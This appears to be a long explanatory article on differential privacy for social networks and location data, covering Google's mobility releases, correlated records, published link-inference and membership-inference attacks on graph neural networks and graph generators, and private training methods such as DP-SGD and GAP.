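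Even a safe cap can distort the result. Rutter, Liu and Rahimian (2026) note in *Differential Privacy for Network Connectedness Indices* that in Britain the number of friends people have varies with their socio-economic status. A low cap could therefore dramatically change estimates of how much rich and poor people mix.

### What edge-level privacy leaves open

Edge-level privacy needs no cap, but it protects each tie only individually. *N2E* (2025) sets out a general rule that a guarantee of ε for one tie weakens to kε for a group of k ties. If ε is 0.1 per tie and Ana has 50 ties, ε for all of them together is 5, so their presence or absence can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 148.

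An attacker can exploit a gap that wide. With an ε of 0.1, the noise on the number of ties has a scale of 10. Someone who knows all the other ties in the network could use the published count to guess whether Ana has 50 ties or none, and would be right about 96% of the time. To get an ε of 1 for all 50 ties together, the company would have to set ε to 0.02 per tie. The noise would then have a scale of 50, the same as for node-level privacy with a cap of 50 ties.

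Edge-level privacy also does not protect facts about people, such as their income. Rutter and colleagues use a hybrid definition in which neighbouring datasets differ either in one tie or in one person's traits. They wanted to publish how many of people's ties connect them to people in other social groups. Other researchers had released such figures from Facebook data with added noise but without a formal privacy guarantee.

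One person's trait affects the figures for all their friends, so hiding it would require a lot of noise. Rutter and colleagues therefore change some people's traits at random before calculating anything, then correct for the errors. If 30% of someone's friends belong to a group and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, 34% will seem to belong on average, and a researcher who knows the 10% can recover the true 30%. In data from 46 villages with 99 to 354 households each, the estimates closely followed the true averages at an ε of 8. That guarantee is loose, since it allows a change in a single tie or trait to alter the probability of a result by a factor of almost 3,000.

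### One visit, one day or a whole trace

For location data, Guan and colleagues distinguish three units of protection. Event-level privacy hides one visit, such as Ana's hospital appointment on Thursday. User-day privacy hides everything she did that Thursday, and user-level privacy hides her whole trace. A habit is hard to protect with the two smaller units, because noise that hides each of Ana's Tuesday evenings at tower 7 may not hide a year of them.

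This is why noise that hid single visits did not stop the membership attack by Guan and colleagues. Event-level privacy with an ε of 1 adds noise with a scale of 1 to each count. The person in the earlier example, whose 100 visits each fall in a different count, adds 100 to the total of those counts, while the noise in that total is typically about 14. User-level privacy with the same ε would need noise with a scale of 100 on every count. Noise that large hardly affects a count of around 10,000, but it makes a count of 12 meaningless.

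Someone who wants a nearby restaurant has a different problem, because they must send an app their own position. Ordinary differential privacy would make the answer useless, since the report would have to look almost the same wherever the person was. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012) therefore lets the protection weaken with distance. If x and x′ are two possible positions, d metres apart, then for any reported position z

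P[report z from x] ≤ e^(ε × d) × P[report z from x′]

Here ε is measured per metre. If it is 0.01, the factor is 2.7 for two places 100 metres apart and about 22,000 for places a kilometre apart. The phone reports a random point, on average 200 metres from its true position, which reveals the neighbourhood to the app but not the building.

Repeated reports also defeat this protection. If the phone sends a new random point from home on 100 evenings, the average of those points will typically be about 22 metres from the home. *Differentially Private Location Privacy in Practice* (2014) found that a service analysing the locations it received could still infer most of the places that mattered to its users.

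Adding noise on each phone also makes counts of people less accurate. If 10,000 phones each add noise with a scale of 1, the typical error in the total is about 141, compared with 1.4 if a trusted server adds noise once. Gibbs, Musolesi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Impact of federated data with local differential privacy for human mobility modeling* that the amount of noise needed limits what researchers can do with such data.

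### Google's mobility data

In April 2020, Google began publishing Community Mobility Reports, which showed how the pandemic had changed the number of visits to shops, parks, stations and workplaces. The data came from users who had turned on Google's location history. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes a guarantee that covers one user's data on one day. Google counted at most four combinations of place type and area per user at each geographic level, such as the county or the country. The ε was 1.76 for these visits, 0.44 for time spent at home and 0.44 for workplaces, for a total of 2.64 a day. Google also withheld figures that were based on fewer than 100 people or that the noise made unreliable.

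The daily guarantee gives little assurance to a person who appears every day. Over a week, the daily values of ε add up to 18.5, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of up to about 100 million depending on whether that person's data is included. This is the worst case, for someone who reaches the contribution limits every day.

*On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice* (Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye, 2022) makes this argument about another Google dataset, which counted how many of 300 million users travelled between each pair of areas each week. Google's researchers had reported an ε of 0.66 and said that an attacker who started with a random guess about whether someone was in the data could become at most 16 percentage points more certain. But that ε covered only one route. For a person who took 70 different routes a week, the total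 was 46.2, and over the year of data it was about 2,400. The critics simulated the attack on phone records. An attacker who knew everyone's trips, including the target's, could tell whether a person with three trips was in the data 70.5% of the time. For one of the critics, who had made 32 different trips in a week, the attacker's certainty would have been 95.4%.

In their reply to that critique, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) agreed that the 16-point limit does not apply to the whole dataset and that they should have been more specific. They added that their areas were larger than the critics had assumed, so the same person would probably have contributed fewer trips, and that no real attacker knows everyone's movements. Houssiau and colleagues had themselves said that such an attacker was probably unrealistic when the data goes only to trusted researchers. The critique therefore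 shows that the guarantee did not hold as stated, but it does not show that anyone could have found a person in the data.

A newer Google system, Environmental Insights Explorer, protects a longer period. It estimates transport emissions for about 50,000 regions, mostly cities or larger areas, from the trips of hundreds of millions of users. *Releasing Large-Scale Human Mobility Histograms with Differential Privacy* (Bian, Cheu and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of about 2 for everything a user does in a week. It also says Google planned to publish figures for 2024 in the spring of 2025.

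People who travel unusually far caused the same difficulty here as hubs do in a graph. One flight can add more kilometres than hundreds of walks, so noise large enough to hide a flight would obscure the figures for walking. Bian and colleagues first rescaled each kind of travel to make them comparable, then capped each user's total. With an ε of 2, the error in the number of trips was 2.8%, compared with 9.1% and 19.5% for two simpler methods.

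| Google release | What ε covers | ε | Upper limit for one user over a week | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Mobility Reports | A user's day | 2.64 | 18.5 | 964 |
| Weekly trip counts | A user's trips on one route in a week | 0.66 | 46.2 | 2,402 |
| Environmental Insights Explorer | A user's week | About 2 | About 2 | About 104 |

The weekly trip counts have the smallest ε but the weakest guarantee for a person, so an ε is uninformative without its privacy unit. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* announces a public register of deployments that lists both ε and the unit.

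None of the yearly totals is a meaningful guarantee, but real attacks may be far less successful than these limits allow. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis by Damien Desfontaines, who co-wrote Google's description of its mobility reports, found that known attacks did not seem immediately applicable to such long-running releases. The thesis leaves open how far the formal limits are from the practical risk. *Anonymization* notes that most deployments cannot rule out every attack in theory, but that a growing body of research suggests they can still offer a good compromise.

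### What other people's records still reveal

Edge-level privacy does not always prevent an observer from working out whether two people are connected, although many papers claim it does. Hehir and colleagues show this with an imaginary beehive that has two queens. Suppose the hive has 100 insects, and any other two insects cooperate with a probability of 60% if the queens cooperate and 40% if they do not. The hive then has about 2,970 ties if the queens cooperate and 1,980 if they do not. Edge-level noise, with a scale of 1, hides the effect of the queens' own tie on the count, but anyone who knows how the hive works can still tell from the total whether the queens cooperate. Even node-level noise, with a scale of 99, would rarely hide a difference of 990 ties.

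The claim would be true if ties formed independently. In general, Hehir and colleagues prove that the protection for a single tie is ε + α, where α measures how much that tie can change the probability of all the others. α is zero for independent ties and grows without limit as the hive gets larger. Real networks fall between these two cases because friends of friends tend to meet.

Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal (2016), in *Dependence Makes You Vulnerable*, regard such correlations as a weakness of differential privacy itself. In their simplest example, a company publishes the noisy sum of two people's values, each between 0 and 1, and the second value includes half of the first. Changing the first value from 0 to 1 then raises the sum by 1.5 instead of 1, so the guarantee weakens from ε to 1.5ε against an observer who knows about the connection. If all n people in a dataset have identical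 values, the guarantee can be n times as weak, according to *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016).

Liu and colleagues also tested this on 6,969 users of Gowalla, a location-sharing app. They grouped users by their most visited places and added noise to the centre of each group. An attacker who knew who was friends with whom learned more about a user's locations than one who ignored friendships.

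Liu and colleagues wrote in a blog post, *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, that the guarantee depends on records being independent. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that it does not. It ensures that nothing bad happens to people because they contributed their data, but not that a fact about them stays secret if others can discover it without their contribution.

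*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) distinguishes the effect of changing a person's answer from the effect of changing the fact behind it. In its example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Changing Ada's answer can affect the result only through her own record, so differential privacy limits the effect by ε, whatever the connection between the two people. Changing her genes could also change Byron's, so the effect could reach the result through both records and be twice as large.

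In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, ten experts defend this limit with the same argument that justified publishing the survey rates in Ema's example. They describe a smoker whose higher cancer risk others can deduce from medical research, even if he took part in no study.

McSherry is right about the mathematics. The Gowalla experiment also has a problem, because some of the leakage it measured was not caused by the release. Liu and colleagues confirmed in reply to him that their attacker learned something even when ε was zero. At that setting the published result reveals nothing, so the information must have come from what the attacker already knew about the user's friends.

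Mittal replied that in social, communication and genetic data, people often cannot keep a secret by withholding their own records, and that engineers apply differential privacy without considering this. McSherry accepted that differential privacy does not prevent overly specific conclusions about people whose records are correlated. The smoking example does not settle such cases because it concerns a pattern in the whole population. A relative's genes or a few friends' locations can reveal much more about a particular person.

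The defence is also harder to apply to a social graph, because a tie between Ana and Dev is private information about both of them. Edge-level privacy compares two networks that differ only in that tie, but neither Ana nor Dev could choose between those two networks. Node-level privacy fits the defence better because it compares the real network with one that lacks Ana and all her ties, including those her friends reported. It still allows others to guess things about Ana from what her friends disclose about themselves.

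One stronger definition, Pufferfish, lets the publisher name the secrets to protect, such as each individual tie, and specify the processes that might have generated the data. The publisher must then add enough noise to hide those secrets under every one of these processes. This gives up the main attraction of differential privacy, which is that its guarantee holds however the data arose. Liu and colleagues propose a method that adds noise according to how strongly records depend on each other. It assumes that the publisher knows the strength of this dependence exactly. If the publisher underestimates it, the noise will be too small.

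## What does a model trained on a graph reveal?

The outputs of a model trained on a graph can reveal who is connected to whom, whose records were in the training data and what traits people have, even if the graph stays secret. In published tests, attackers often did far better than chance, but they could have guessed many of the links without the model, because linked nodes tend to be alike. Most of the tests used networks of scientific papers or molecules. In the few that used social networks, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, not commercial systems.

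### How ties get into a prediction

A company might train a model on its social graph to detect fake accounts or to guess what customers will buy. Such models are often graph neural networks (GNNs), the kind that Creţu and colleagues used to recognise phone customers. They rely on message passing: in each round, the network recalculates every node's numbers by mixing them with those of its neighbours. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, gives the rule for a common design, the graph convolutional network:

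new hᵢ = σ(W × Σ hⱼ / √(dᵢ × dⱼ))

In the first round, h holds the recorded facts about each node, such as how often a person calls at night, and in later rounds it holds the results of the previous round. The sum covers node i and its neighbours, and d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. W is a table of weights that the network learns in training, and σ turns negative numbers into zero. After the last round, the network converts each node's numbers into a probability for each label, such as 97% genuine and 3% fake.

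This example uses only Dev, Ema and Farid from the six-person graph. Dev talks with Ema, and Ema talks with Farid. Each person's starting number is how many late-night calls they make a week, which is six for Dev and zero for the other two. For simplicity, each round replaces a person's number with the plain average of that number and their contacts' numbers.

| | Dev | Ema | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|
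| Start | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| After one round | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |

If Dev makes 12 late-night calls instead of 6, every number in the table doubles. After one round, Farid's number is still 0. After two rounds it is 2 instead of 1, because the effect of Dev's calls has reached Farid through Ema. If Ema and Farid did not talk, nothing Dev did could change Farid's number. In general, a change to one node affects another node's output only if a path joins them with no more steps than the network has rounds.

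An attacker can exploit this in two ways. First, mixing makes linked people more alike, so similar outputs suggest a tie. Dev and Ema, for example, start six calls apart and are one apart after the first round. Second, if the attacker can change one person's data, anyone whose output changes as a result must be connected to that person.

### Links guessed from similar outputs

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical social network that uses a vendor's software to detect fake accounts. The social network sends the vendor some of the model's predictions to help it fix errors, but doesn't share the graph. In the simplest attack, the vendor compares the predicted probabilities for pairs of accounts and guesses that the most similar pairs are linked.

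The researchers tested this on three citation networks, in which the nodes are scientific papers, and on five chemical datasets. The AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors, was 0.959 on the citation network Citeseer but only 0.635 on the chemical dataset ENZYMES.

An attacker could have achieved much of this success without the model. Papers that cite each other often use the same words, so comparing only the recorded attributes of the Citeseer papers would give an AUC of 0.878. On six of the eight datasets, an attacker who already had the attributes would have done better by comparing those than by comparing the model's outputs.

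The model was more useful to an attacker who already knew half the links and could learn from them what linked pairs look like. Using only the model's outputs, this attacker reached an AUC between 0.88 and 0.97, and adding attributes raised it above 0.95 on seven of the eight datasets. Most attacks also beat a conventional method that predicts missing links from the known ones. But that method ignored attributes, so its results probably understate what an attacker could do without the model.

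The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare links are. He, Jia and colleagues tested equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. On Citeseer, a simple clustering method found 99% of the linked pairs, and 79% of the pairs it picked were linked. But in the whole network, only about one pair in 1,200 is linked. If an attacker checked every pair at the same error rates, only about one in 330 of the pairs picked would be linked. The 79% is still a fair guide for someone who already thinks two particular people are as likely as not to be connected, such as a suspicious spouse.

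Hiding part of the output did little to stop the attack. When the model returned only its two highest probabilities for each node, the AUC for the attacker who knew half the links fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer. The largest drop was on a chemical dataset, from 0.961 to 0.855. *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes later attacks that combine the model's outputs with the text attached to each node.

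### Links guessed from influence

In 2022, Fan Wu and colleagues presented LinkTeller, an attack based on influence. The attacker changes one node's data, requests new predictions, and sees which nodes' predictions change. In the three-person example, giving Dev six more late-night calls raises Ema's final number by 1.7 and Farid's by 1, while the numbers for people with no path to Dev don't change.

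Homophily cannot produce this signal. Two strangers with identical habits may get identical predictions, but changing one stranger's habits does not change the other's prediction. An attacker who changes one person's data and sees another person's prediction change therefore learns something about the graph that comparing profiles could not show.

However, a changed prediction does not prove a direct tie. Farid's prediction changes when Dev's data is altered, although the two never talk. Predictions for direct contacts often change more, as Ema's does here, but the prediction for someone with hundreds of contacts may barely change when any one contact's data is altered. The attack also works only if the attacker can submit altered data and the company then runs the model on its hidden graph. If the company instead calculates predictions from its own records and returns only the results, the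 attack won't work unless the attacker can change those records, for example by editing their own profile.

### Leakage from embeddings

Companies sometimes share a node's embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network calculates before it makes a prediction, because other teams can reuse it for many purposes. An embedding can contain hundreds of numbers, whereas a prediction of whether an account is fake contains two, so an attacker has more to compare. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, list earlier attacks that used embeddings to infer people's attributes, detect who was in the training data and rebuild the graph.

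Replacing names with embeddings therefore does not anonymise a social graph. Some methods are designed to give connected nodes similar embeddings, so an attacker can guess that the people with the most similar embeddings are connected. As with predictions, though, two people may have similar embeddings because they are alike, without being connected. To measure what the embeddings add, a researcher would have to compare the attack with one that uses only people's public profiles.

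### Whose records were in the training data

Suppose health officials trace the contacts of infected people and train a GNN on the resulting graph to predict who will fall ill. An outsider who could tell that Ana was in the training data would learn that she had been exposed or infected.

Olatunji, Nejdl and Khosla showed in 2021 how an attacker can infer which nodes a graph neural network (GNN) was trained on. The attacker first trains an imitation of the target model on other data. Because they know which nodes they used, they can train a second model to distinguish those nodes from others by the imitation's predictions. They then apply this second model to the target's predictions. The attack works because neural networks tend to make more confident predictions about the examples they were trained on.

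In 2026, Khosla examined how the success of such attacks depends on the graph. The study measures it by membership advantage, which is the share of members the attacker recognises minus the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members, at the cut-off where this difference is largest:

advantage = max (true positive rate − false positive rate)

An attacker who recognises 80% of members and wrongly picks 10% of non-members has an advantage of 0.7, while guessing gives zero.

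Khosla trained three kinds of GNN on two citation networks and a network of Wikipedia articles, using 10% or 50% of the nodes, chosen by random or snowball sampling. Random sampling gives every node the same chance of being chosen, but often leaves out a node's neighbours. In the citation network Cora, the average node has 3.9 links, but only 0.3 in a random tenth of the network. Snowball sampling starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours. It preserves more links (1.7 per node) but favours well-connected nodes and covers some parts of the network much better than others.

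The study also varied which links the model used when it answered the attacker's queries. The "original" links in the table are those within the training set and those within the rest of the graph, but not those between the two. The accuracy gap is the drop in the model's accuracy from training nodes to new nodes, as a percentage of its accuracy on training nodes. These results are for a graph convolutional network trained on a tenth of Cora.

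| Links used for the query | Random sample: gap | Random sample: advantage | Snowball sample: gap | Snowball sample: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 0.76 | 29% | 0.66 |
| All | 17% | 0.24 | 23% | 0.47 |
| None | 37% | 0.63 | 44% | 0.52 |

When the model is given the original links, a training node has the same neighbours as it did during training, so the model's prediction for it is typical of a training node. Adding the missing links brings in neighbours the node did not have during training, which can make the prediction less typical. An attacker who knows the whole population network, but not which ties the contact tracers recorded, may therefore be worse at identifying training nodes than one who knows only the ties in the training data.

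Snowball samples usually leaked more than random ones, though the 0.66 in the table is an exception. With the original links, the advantage for the two other kinds of network rose from 0.66 to 0.84 and from 0.71 to 0.83 with snowball sampling. Khosla suggests that a network trained on a snowball sample is repeatedly trained on similar surroundings and so responds more distinctively to its training nodes.

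An attacker can also guess who is in the training data without using the model. If they know that the researchers used snowball sampling, they can infer that well-connected people are more likely to be included, much as they can guess links from homophily. A fair test of a model's leakage should subtract what an attacker could guess this way.

### Why the accuracy gap is an incomplete sign

For GNNs, the accuracy gap can be a misleading warning sign of leakage. Developers often use it because a model that does much better on its training data may have memorised that data. In the table, however, removing all links from the queries to the randomly trained model widened the gap from 21% to 37% but reduced the attacker's advantage from 0.76 to 0.63.

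Khosla found a clearer case in PubMed, a larger citation network, after training the same kind of model on a snowball sample of half the nodes. The gap was 1.9% whether the queries used all links or none, but the attacker's advantage was 0.26 with all links and 0.04 with none. A developer who checked only the gap would have missed the difference between a noticeable leak and almost none. One reason may be that accuracy measures only whether the most probable label is right, while an attacker can use all the probabilities.

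Models trained on more nodes leaked less. On Cora, with random sampling and the original links, training on half the nodes instead of a tenth reduced the attacker's advantage from 0.76 to 0.27. On PubMed, training on half the nodes gave an advantage of 0.03. All these figures assume a well-informed attacker, who knew for a tenth of the nodes whether each was in the training set and used them as examples. Khosla made this assumption to isolate the effect of the links, so the comparisons are more informative than the individual values.

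### Why linked nodes complicate privacy audits

Auditors use membership attacks to check whether a model provides the differential privacy that its developer promises. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 80% of members but also labels 10% of non-members as members. It is then eight times as likely to label a member as a member as it is to label a non-member as one. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so ε must be at least about 2.1, and a developer who had promised an ε of 1 would have made a mistake.

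This reasoning requires members and non-members to be exchangeable, which means that swapping one for the other before training would give an equally probable dataset. Khosla proves that exchangeability can fail when the training graph contains only the sampled nodes and the ties among them. If an auditor swaps a member for a non-member, the neighbourhoods of other nodes change too, and the sampling may never have been able to produce the resulting graph.

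In the six-person graph, Farid's only contact is Ema, so a snowball sample that starts from Dev can reach Farid only through her. Someone who knows that the sample started from Dev and includes Farid can conclude that it also includes Ema, without querying the model. No amount of noise added during training would prevent this inference. An auditor who counted it as a successful attack would blame the model for a leak caused by the sampling.

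The difficulty does not arise if the network uses the full graph during training and the developer picks the training nodes at random, because members and non-members then remain exchangeable. Khosla did not audit any model trained with differential privacy, so the size of the error in a real audit is unknown. But the proof is a good reason to be wary of any ε that an auditor calculates from attacks on a GNN, at least until the auditor has shown how much the attacker could learn from the sampling alone.

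### When a language model reads the profiles

Many nodes come with text, such as a user's posts or a paper's abstract. Older systems convert this text into numbers with simple methods such as counting words. Newer ones use a language model, either to convert the text directly or to write explanations of it first. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether using a language model makes GNNs leak more private information. The study combined six ways of using language models with seven kinds of GNN, for 42 configurations, and used ten datasets and six attacks.

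Two of the attacks infer that people are linked when the model's outputs for them are similar, and two infer whether someone was in the training data. The other two infer a person's label, such as an interest. One guesses the most common label among the target's neighbours. The other connects a fake node to the target and uses the model's predictions to infer the target's label. An attacker could do this on a social network by opening an account and persuading the target to accept a friend request.

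He, Wen and colleagues found that GNNs with language-model features generally leaked more about links, labels and membership than those with simple text features. Different ways of using a language model gave similar results for links and labels, which suggests that richer text features in general are responsible. On a network of recent papers, the language-model features brought linked nodes closer together and pushed unlinked ones further apart. They also widened the gap in the model's confidence between training nodes and other nodes.

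It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the graph. A good language model gives two papers on the same subject similar numbers whether or not one cites the other, and papers usually cite work on their own subject. An attacker with a language model and the public abstracts could therefore make many of the same guesses without the GNN. The majority vote does not need the GNN either, and it needs no model at all if the neighbours have disclosed their labels. The comparison with simple text features shows that the newer systems are easier to attack, but not that they reveal more about the ties.

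Two of the main datasets describe people, one covering 11,339 Instagram users and the other 33,434 Reddit users. The language models improved the GNN's accuracy much less on these than on some other data.

| Dataset | Accuracy with simple text features | Best accuracy with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram users | 63.7% | 67.7% |
| Reddit users | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Recent papers | 55.4% | 72.3% |
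| Products | 65.6% | 83.1% |

A social network would therefore have less reason to accept extra leakage than a service that classifies papers or products. The task in both social datasets was to sort users into two groups, so even the best models did little better than a coin toss would if the groups were equal in size.

The audit also tested defences that add noise before training, mainly on the network of recent papers. Six ways of adding noise to the text features, each with an ε of 5, weakened the attacks on links, labels and membership to varying degrees but also significantly reduced model accuracy. He, Wen and colleagues did not adapt the link attack to the noise, so a more careful attacker might do better than their results suggest.

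Randomly changing which nodes are linked also weakened the link attack, but they judged this a poor trade-off. The arithmetic explains why. With an ε of 5, the standard method flips about 0.7% of all pairs from linked to unlinked or the reverse. That sounds harmless, but this network has 13,167 papers and therefore about 87 million pairs. The method would add around 580,000 false links to the 23,735 real ones. (Methods that add noise during training are the subject of the next section.)

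### Models that generate graphs

A publisher might hope to avoid these problems by releasing artificial graphs from a generator. Many recent generators are diffusion models, which are trained by adding noise to real graphs step by step and learning to remove it. A trained model can then turn pure noise into a new graph. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on three such models, each trained on collections of small graphs.

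To recover training graphs, researchers generated 1,000 graphs with a trained model and looked for pairs that were nearly the same. A model that has memorised a graph will probably produce several close copies of it, each with different errors. Keeping only the edges that two copies share removes many of these errors.

The attack exactly recovered between 3% and 22% of the training graphs, depending on the model and the data. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 36%, but in its results that is the largest share recovered approximately.) It recovered 7% to 15% for two collections built from the film database IMDB, the closest of the six collections to social networks. Treating the generated graphs as copies of training graphs recovered at most 5%.

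Some exact matches may be coincidences. The graphs in one collection average about six nodes, and only 156 different six-node graphs exist, so a generator could easily produce one of the training graphs without having memorised it. The IMDB graphs are larger, averaging 13 and 20 nodes, so accidental matches are less likely. A researcher could measure the coincidences by checking how often the recovered graphs match real ones that the generator never used.

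The membership attack gives stronger evidence of memorisation because it makes this kind of comparison. The attacker gives the model a graph, asks for 100 variations, and checks how much they resemble one another. The variations tend to be more alike if the graph was in the training data. The attack's AUC was 0.96 or higher on the IMDB collections and 0.83 to 0.85 on the largest collection, which has more than 130,000 molecules. When the attacker practised on a different collection from the one being attacked, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. If each graph were one person's circle of contacts, the attacker would be learning whether that person was in the data.

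Wang and colleagues also count inferring general properties of the training data, such as the average number of ties, as an attack. In one case their estimate was off by only 0.005 from a true average of 5.27. But a generator is supposed to reproduce such averages, and they reveal little about any one person, though they could still be a trade secret.

As a defence, the researchers changed the edges that mattered least for a separate prediction task. Altering the equivalent of 10% of the edges in the generated graphs reduced the AUC of the membership attack on one IMDB collection from 0.995 to about 0.53, which is close to guessing. The altered graphs were still almost as useful for classifying graphs. This worked much better than adding noise to a published social graph usually does, but an attacker who practised on altered graphs might regain some accuracy.

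### Models of movement

Models that recommend a next destination or generate artificial traces can leak personal data even without message passing, because they can memorise individual journeys. Suppose a phone company trains a model to predict where customers will go next. Someone who knows the routine of one customer, Ana, enters a night at tower 12 and a Thursday morning at tower 40. The model predicts that the next stop is tower 23, by the hospital.

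The answer might reflect a general pattern, such as many people from the same office visiting a clinic on Thursdays, or it might come from Ana's trace alone. Four points are usually enough to single out one trace, so a query with a few known points may match only one person's record in the training data. The company could find out which by training a second model without Ana's trace. If the second model no longer predicts the hospital, the first was revealing her appointment.

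The same test applies to a generator of artificial traces and to a large mobility model trained on many cities. A model trained on more data is less likely to rely on any one trace, though unusual journeys remain at risk. The percentages from the graph experiments cannot be used to estimate this risk, because the attacks in those experiments depend on links between nodes or on comparing whole graphs.

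### From citation networks to people

Message passing uses the same arithmetic whether the nodes are papers or people, so edges affect predictions in social graphs in the same ways. The success rates don't carry over, because they depend on homophily (how alike linked nodes are), which varies even among the benchmarks. In Cora, on average 83% of a paper's neighbours share its label, compared with 25% of an article's neighbours in the Wikipedia network. Homophily was also low among the Flickr users that Zheleva and Getoor studied.

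*LinkThief* (2024) tests link inference against GNNs trained on real social ties, using data on users of the streaming site Twitch in five regions and Facebook networks from five American colleges. This is closer to the situation that worries people, but the test again used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Researchers are also extending membership attacks to models trained on graphs from several fields at once, as Luo, Sun and colleagues do in *Privacy Auditing of Multi-Domain Graph Pre-Trained Model Under Membership Inference Attacks*.

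An outsider usually sees much less of a commercial system than these attackers do. A social network shows its users a short list of suggested friends, not exact probabilities for every account. Even so, such suggestions were enough to harm the performer whose private account Facebook recommended to her fans. The network can also limit the number of queries and retrain the model often. Commercial systems have larger training sets, which may reduce leakage about membership, as they did in Khosla's experiments. Employees, contractors and business partners can have much better access, and He, Jia and colleagues had these attackers in mind.

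## How can a model be trained on graphs with less leakage, and at what cost?

A developer can limit how much any one person affects a model by adding noise during training. Graphs need much more noise than ordinary data, because each person's data enters the calculations for many others. In published tests, models trained this way usually did better than models that ignored ties between people, but they were about 2 to 20 percentage points less accurate than models trained without protection. Noise in training does not limit what a model reveals when it looks up people's current ties to answer a query.

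### Clipping and noise

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples. For each one, it calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers that shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and a detectable effect on the model.

The standard private training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). DP-SGD then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. Since one example can change the sum by at most 1, enough noise makes it hard to tell whether that example was included.

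Sampling batches at random strengthens the privacy guarantee, because any given example is absent from most steps. If a step has an ε of 1 for the examples in the batch, and each batch is a random 1% of the data, the ε for that step falls to about 0.017.

All this assumes that each person contributes one example. Suppose a GNN with two rounds of message passing is trained on the six-person graph. Ana's data then affects the predictions for Ben, Chloe and Dev, who talk with her, and for Ema, who talks with Dev. Removing Ana changes five gradients instead of one.

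Daigavane, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Level Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks*, calculated how quickly this number can grow. If each person has at most K links and the network has r rounds, one person can affect up to

1 + K + K² + … + Kʳ

training examples. With ten links and two rounds, that is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111, and a third round makes it 1,111. To hide 111 changes at once, the noise has to be 111 times as large as for one. Random batches help here too: if each batch contains a tenth of the examples, only about 11 of the 111 will be in it on average. But a batch can contain more of them by chance, and the guarantee has to allow for that.

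### Limiting how far one person's data travels

Many people have more than ten links, so Daigavane and colleagues remove some before training. Their program limits how many neighbourhoods each person can appear in, because a celebrity could appear in thousands of them even if each person's prediction drew on a limited number of contacts. It keeps a random selection of each person's links and leaves anyone still over the limit out of everyone else's neighbourhood. It then trains on random batches of neighbourhoods, adding enough noise to hide one person's appearance in the maximum number of them.

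*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (2023) argues that the noise still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Using only one round avoids much of this noise because it reduces the 111 examples to 11. The loss in accuracy may be small. When Daigavane and colleagues tested their private model on a separate part of a citation network, it was right for 56.1% of papers with one round and 56.0% with two.

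This guarantee has two gaps that matter for social networks. The proof requires directed links, such as who viewed whose posts, so that changing one person's list of links leaves everyone else's list alone. Mutual friendships don't meet this requirement because each one appears on both people's lists. The guarantee also covers only the trained weights, and when the model makes a prediction, it uses the person's full neighbourhood with no noise.

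In *Learning Privately from Graphs*, Saha, Jacob and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by following each link with a fixed probability each time the program builds a neighbourhood. If that probability is 10%, a particular two-step path is followed 1% of the time. In the example with ten links and two rounds, one person then affects an average of 3 examples (1 + 1 + 1) instead of 111. For a network with three rounds, at most five links per person and 1,000 training steps, they calculated that following a quarter of the links keeps ε below 10, compared with around 1,000 when every link is followed.

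They also rule out deleting a person's repeated appearances from each batch. This cannot provide node-level privacy, because which appearances the program deletes depends on the links it is supposed to hide.

### Adding noise to what neighbours contribute

Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, add noise to the information that passes between neighbours. Their method has three stages:

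1. A small neural network condenses each person's own data into 16 numbers without using any ties.
2. The program scales each person's list of numbers to length 1, adds up the lists of that person's contacts and adds noise to the total. It can repeat this to bring in contacts of contacts.
3. A second neural network learns to make predictions from the noisy totals and never sees the ties.

Removing one edge changes one total by at most 1 in each round, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size. The program also calculates the totals once and reuses them, so the privacy cost depends on the number of rounds, r, and not on the hundreds of training steps. For noise with standard deviation σ, the edge-level guarantee is

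ε = r/(2σ²) + √(2r × ln(1/δ))/σ

With two rounds and a δ of one in ten million, an ε of 4 requires a σ of about 2.1. The noise across 16 numbers then has a typical length of about 8.5. The total for someone with 60 similar contacts can have a length of almost 60, so most of the information survives. For someone with two contacts, the length is at most 2, so the noise obscures it. Sajadmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly on graphs where people have few ties.

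For node-level privacy, the developer also has to cap each person's ties and train both neural networks with DP-SGD. Hiding 100 ties takes ten times as much noise as hiding one, because the changes are spread over 100 different people's totals and their combined length is √100, or 10, times that of a single change. Predictions use the same noisy totals, so this method also protects ties after training.

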